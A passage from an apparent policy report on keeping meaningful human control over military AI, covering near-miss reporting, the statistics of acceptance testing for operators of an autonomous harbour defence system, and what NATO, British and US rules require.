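| The software version, its mode and settings, and the exact input and output | To reproduce the error and see whether an update has fixed it | Automatic log |
| The source and date of each piece of information | To find old data, and checks that depend on the same source | Automatic log |
| What the operator thought before and after seeing the output | To tell automation bias from lack of knowledge | Interview within a day or two |
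| The time available, the checks that were possible and the checks the operator made | To find out whether the operator had a real chance to intervene | Log and interview |
| Who caught the error, and what made them look | To protect or copy the checks that work | Interview |
| What turned out to be true | To separate real errors from false alarms | Follow-up, sometimes months later |
| How often people used the system without a problem | To calculate an error rate | Automatic log |

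The last row is easy to neglect because it covers uneventful days, but those days are needed to calculate the error rate. Twelve errors is a rate of 3% over 400 uses and 0.1% over 12,000.

The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to make them. Suppose one unit has 50 near misses in a year and reports 40, while another has 100 and reports five. A commander who punished the first unit for reporting more would be punishing the safer and more honest one. Civil aviation deals with this partly through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The system removes names from reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

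Armed forces could adopt a similar reporting system, but they could not promise immunity for a suspected war crime, and some reports would contain secrets that even other units should not see. For those reports, they could share a short version with the location and target removed, such as "the software kept an old classification after the site changed use". An independent team with security clearances could hold the full report.

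The reports also have to reach people who can act on them. If the press accounts of Minab are right, someone recorded the problem seven years before the strike, but the note stayed in a separate system. Crow and Warren, two members of Congress, have cited the Pentagon's inspector general in raising concerns about staff leaving the department's civilian-protection work. A military system would therefore need named people who must answer each report by a deadline, with the authority to correct a target database or suspend a software function while they investigate.

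## Turning human control into requirements and acceptance tests

Armed forces can learn what operators need from near misses and experiments, but a supplier builds what its contract requires. A finding about operators' time or awareness binds the supplier only if the contract states it as a requirement and includes a pass-or-fail test before the system is accepted.

### The blanks in the NATO draft

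The NATO task group's draft requirements, which Boardman and McNeish published, cover all six dimensions of control but leave the measurable parts in square brackets. The requirement on time, for example, is to provide "[sufficient time]" for trained people to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. The drafts do not yet meet Boardman and McNeish's definition of a requirement, which is an unambiguous statement that someone can test or measure.

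For the night watch at the naval harbour, where an uncrewed boat fires 40 seconds after the software flags a craft unless the operator presses "hold", a navy might fill in the blanks like this:

| Dimension | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The console offers every response that at least three out of ten experienced watch officers named in interviews, such as hailing the craft by loudspeaker |
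| Ability to influence the system | "Hold" works until one second before firing, and no boat fires outside the area the operator has drawn on the map |
| Time | When the software flags a harmless craft, trained operators press "hold" in time in at least 95% of cases |
| Understanding of the situation | When testers freeze the simulation, operators correctly answer 90% of questions about where nearby craft are and where they will be in two minutes |
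| Understanding of the system | At 90% of freezes, operators know which camera produced the latest flag and how old the image is |
| Ability to predict the system | In new scenes, operators foresee at least 80% of the software's wrong flags |

These numbers are only illustrations, and Boardman and McNeish expect each project to work out its own. The draft wording also doesn't define "appropriately trained" people, so a supplier whose system fails could blame their training. The contract should therefore name the course and its length.

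### A test of "sufficient time"

To test the time requirement, the navy could randomly select 59 watchkeepers who have passed the normal course. Each would work a three-hour watch in a simulator, with the usual number of flags. At unpredictable moments, the software would flag one harmless craft, such as a pilot boat with a broken light, and one real attacker.

The operator succeeds by pressing "hold" for the pilot boat within 40 seconds and letting the uncrewed boat fire at the attacker. The test includes an attacker because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by pressing "hold" for every flag. The navy also has to decide beforehand how to treat trials in which equipment fails. It can repeat a trial if the simulator crashes, but a frozen console should count as a failure because the console could also freeze on duty.

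Suppose all 59 succeed. If the true success rate were only 95%, the chance of this would be

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

If the true success rate were 95%, the chance of 59 trials without a failure would be 4.8%, and a lower rate would make that chance even smaller. After 59 trials without a failure, the navy can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%. With 58 trials the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest number that supports the claim. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% with the same confidence would take 2,995 trials without a failure.

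With one failure in 59 trials, the navy could claim a success rate of only about 92% with the same confidence. The observed rate would be 98%, but a system with a true rate of 95% would do at least that well about 20% of the time. To claim 95% despite one failure, the navy would have needed 93 trials.

The navy cannot add 34 trials after seeing the failure. That would give a system with a true rate of 95% a second chance to pass, raising its overall chance of passing from 4.8% to about 7.5%. It has to set the number of trials and permitted failures in advance.

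A short test is also risky for the supplier. A good system with a true success rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. If the navy instead ran 181 trials and allowed four failures, it would be equally protected against accepting a bad system, and the good one would pass about 70% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so each operator faces only one harmless craft. If ten operators did six trials each, one slow operator could fail several. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between one person's results, the 60 trials would provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a claim of only 88%.

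If the 59 trials were spread over clear weather, fog, jamming and heavy harbour traffic, each condition would get only about 15. Success in all 15 fog trials would show only that the success rate in fog is at least 82%. To make the full claim for every condition, testers could have all 59 operators work one watch in each, or 236 watches in total. They would need to vary the order and the type of harmless craft so that operators did not learn what to look for.

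The navy can't tell from statistics whether 95% is good enough. If the software wrongly flags 20 harmless craft a year, a 95% success rate means the boats will fire at about one of them.

### Why operators passed or failed

A count of successes does not explain them. US Defense Department guidance from 2024, which covers 13 human factors concepts, asks testers to link behaviour, surveys and interviews to the same mission outcome. In the harbour test, that means asking about the two flags that mattered, not the whole watch. Three operators' records might look like this:

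| Response to the pilot boat | Time pressure (0–100) | Explanation | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed "hold" after 38 seconds | 90 | Recognised the boat early but had trouble finding the button | A pass with two seconds to spare; move the button |
| Pressed "hold" after 9 seconds | 20 | Holds every flag at night and calls the patrol | A fail, because the same habit let the attacker through |
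| Did nothing | 15 | Thought the software had checked the list of expected craft | A fail that more time would not have prevented; show which checks the software has made |

The average time pressure is 42, which would not cause concern. A tester with only the pass and fail results might also ask the supplier for a longer delay before firing, but this would not help either operator who failed.

### Three guides to choosing methods

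Before writing tests, a project has to decide which methods to use and when. In *A framework of human factors methods*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2024) match methods to each phase of the defence life cycle. They based the framework on a review of existing methods and a series of workshops, and they stress starting early. They also want researchers to develop methods for considering ethical principles when a force first identifies what it needs. In the harbour case, that is the time to ask whether the navy needs boats that fire without approval at all, because by the acceptance trial everyone will be focused on testing the "hold" button.

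The December 2025 report by the NATO Science and Technology Organization identifies 17 methods, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector. They extend beyond the operator's console and include design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The report stresses that there is no universal solution and uses a "bow-tie" model to show how the methods relate to each other.

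Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the NATO task group, explain the reasoning behind the model in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024). They put meaningful human control at the centre and connect the individual person and machine to larger systems, organisations, society and the environment. This wider view is useful because a system can pass a test at the console and then fail when the harbour command cuts the night watch from two people to one.

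Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish effective control from meaningful control. In their view, a drug dealer may have effective control of an attack dog, but they would call control "meaningful" only in cases such as a police officer with a well-trained dog. An acceptance test that measured only how reliably the dog obeyed would give both handlers the same score.

Salmon and colleagues' framework helps a project decide when to use a method, the NATO model shows which part of the wider system a method covers, and the US guidance explains how to connect the results. The buyer still has to choose the pass mark. The NATO STO symposium summary calls for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control, which suggests that the field does not yet have them.

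### What British policy requires

In Britain, the main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. Projects must apply human-centred design throughout a system's life, write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria, and involve users in testing, including after updates and retraining. An analysis of how people and AI divide the work must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them.

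JSP 936 requires human factors evidence but sets no minimum for operators' performance. It only recommends using suitable human factors methods (the wording is "should"). A project could adopt the criterion "80% of users find the console easy to use" and comply without timing any operators.

Military projects must also follow the Ministry of Defence's established process for human factors integration. The guidance for this process, *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), explains that capability depends on more than equipment performance. However, according to a footnote in JSP 936, neither this process nor its associated standard specifically addresses AI. The second part of JSP 936, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, might fill some of this gap, but outsiders can't check because it is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*.

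JSP 936 allows some leeway even on requirements worded as "must". Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

JSP 936 also has a weakness in how it decides who approves a project. The level of approval depends on the ethical risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". If the harbour project lists the operator's "hold" button as a safeguard, it could receive a lower risk rating, and need approval from less senior people, before anyone has shown that operators can press the button in time. Approvers could avoid this by not counting human control as a safeguard until operators have passed a test.

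JSP 936 is written mainly for the ministry's own staff, so a supplier's obligations depend largely on its contract. The law firm Burges Salmon, commenting on a guide for industry, advises suppliers that both evidence about the whole system and figures for the model matter. For example, a supplier that reports only that its software labels 97% of boats correctly has not shown what happens to the other 3%.

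### What US rules require

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that trained operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing, and more testing after the system changes. A tester would need human factors evidence to show that a weapon meets most of these requirements, but the directive does not specify how fast or accurate operators must be. It generally does not cover software that only recommends targets, although such software can influence a strike just as much.

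US law requires operational testing before major weapons programmes enter full production. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees these tests to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. In January 2026, his AI strategy set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This leaves fewer people to oversee the testing of software that changes more often.

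### How a system can pass and still fail in service

Hand-picking the crew is the easiest way to spoil the harbour test. If the best quarter of watchkeepers succeed 99% of the time and the rest 93%, the average is 94.5%, just below the requirement. A test using only that best quarter would still have a 55% chance of 59 straight successes. DARPA's swarm trials had a similar problem, since both commanders had helped develop the system. Choosing watchkeepers by lot prevents this, provided their commanders do not excuse the weaker ones.

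Mild scenarios have the same effect but are harder to notice. JSP 936 requires developers to test AI under boundary conditions and in realistic edge cases, and to keep the data for the final check separate from the training data. Testers could apply the same rule to people, because a supplier that has seen the test scenarios can adjust the display and the training course to suit them. An independent team should therefore write the scenarios and keep them secret until the trial.

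Tests can also mislead when crews are required to use the system. Operators ordered to leave automatic firing on for the whole watch may show that they can supervise it, but on duty they might switch it off after two false alarms, or stop looking at the flags and leave everything to the boats. Testers could let some crews use the system as they like and record what they do. If half of those crews switch off automatic firing, the navy learns that crews may not use it on duty, which 59 successes would not have shown.

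Earlier test results may no longer apply after a software update. JSP 936 requires testers to check both old and new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well. Repeating 236 watches for every monthly update would take 2,832 watches a year, which no navy would do.

Testers can reuse some old results if they have kept the exact response times. Suppose an update makes the boats fire after 30 seconds instead of 40, and 11 of the 59 operators took longer than 30 seconds in the original test. The success rate would fall to 48 out of 59, or 81%. This estimate could be too pessimistic, since operators might hurry if they knew they had less time. Even so, the estimate is a good reason to hold back the update until some operators have tried it.

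Tests of the software alone can miss changes in how people use it. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 50 harmless craft in every 1,000 flags and operators catch 96% of these mistakes, so the boats fire at two. The new version wrongly flags only ten, but operators come to trust it and catch only 70%, so the boats fire at three. The software makes fewer mistakes, but the boats fire at more harmless craft. To detect this, the navy would have to test people who have used the new version for some time.

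Joining systems can also invalidate a successful test result. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system individually but lose control of the combination. Suppose the harbour operator also has to check flags from a diver-detection system. Each system sends six flags an hour, and each flag takes 34 seconds to deal with. When a boat flag appears, there is nearly a 5% chance that the operator still has more than six seconds' work left on a diver flag, which leaves too little time to deal with the boat flag. These delays alone would use up almost all the failures the requirement allows. In a real attack, flags would probably arrive together more often.

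For this reason, Boardman and McNeish recommend reassessing systems when forces connect them. They also want units to be able to reassess control quickly during an operation, though they expect this to be difficult. A deployed unit will rarely have 59 spare operators, but it could test a few of its own people on the worst combinations and, if they fail, limit what the system may do.

### Why projects leave the work out

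Under JSP 936, projects must use human-centred design but only "should" give it adequate resources. A manager with a fixed budget can therefore keep the activity in the plan and cut its funding. This saves money immediately, but an awkward "hold" button may add costs to someone else's budget years later.

Fast software development makes human factors work easier to postpone. JSP 936 describes how teams that release software continuously may be planning and writing the next version while they test an earlier one. If operators struggle with version 4 when version 6 is nearly finished, the team will be tempted to leave the problem for version 7. JSP 936 warns that postponed problems like this become harder and more expensive to fix as they build up.

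The ministry also has no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles, so a project may not know whom to hire. User trials that count as research must follow the ministry's rules on human participants, which can add time. These rules protect the operators, but if a manager hasn't planned for them until a month before delivery, the delay is a strong reason to skip the trial.

Responsibility for a failed test can also be unclear. Engineers can usually trace a requirement for ordinary software to the code that meets it, but with machine learning they often can't. If operators foresee only 60% of the software's wrong flags, the supplier may blame the operators' training, the trainers may blame the display, and the display's designers may blame the model. A contract can prevent some of these disputes by stating who pays for a repeat test after each kind of failure.

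### Whether testing takes too long

The strongest argument against such tests is that they delay equipment, and people die while they wait for it. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) puts the doubling time for AI capabilities at four months. At that rate, a model that spent a year in testing would be three doublings behind the newest one by the time it was deployed. An enemy that skipped the tests would field better models sooner.

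A high pass mark can also keep a worse arrangement in use. Suppose sentries without AI correctly hold their fire in 85% of cases involving a harmless boat. If the navy requires 95% and so rejects a system that achieves 92%, more harmless boats will be hit. JSP 936 partly addresses this by requiring projects to consider existing performance targets when AI replaces an older method. If the navy decided that matching the sentries was enough in an emergency, 19 successes in 19 trials would show a rate of at least 85%.

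The trials need not take long. With eight simulators, each running two watches a day, the navy could finish all 236 harbour watches in 15 days. It could prepare the scenarios while the supplier was still building the boats. Much of the delay would probably come from finding out at the end that nobody had agreed on a pass mark or set aside any operators.

Armed forces can also release a system in stages. JSP 936 requires a clear definition of the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably, and allows limits on place, time and function. If operators pass in clear weather but have not yet been tested in fog, the navy could permit automatic firing only in clear weather and require approval for each shot in fog. It would get some of the benefit of automatic firing immediately and could extend its use as test results came in.

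This works only if the limits hold under pressure. An attacker can wait for fog, and a commander who has seen the boats perform well for a month will want to leave automatic firing on. If the software enforces the limit, the commander cannot switch on automatic firing in fog, even when that might save the harbour. If the limit is only a written rule, the commander can ignore it, leaving the operator to supervise the boats in conditions nobody has tested.
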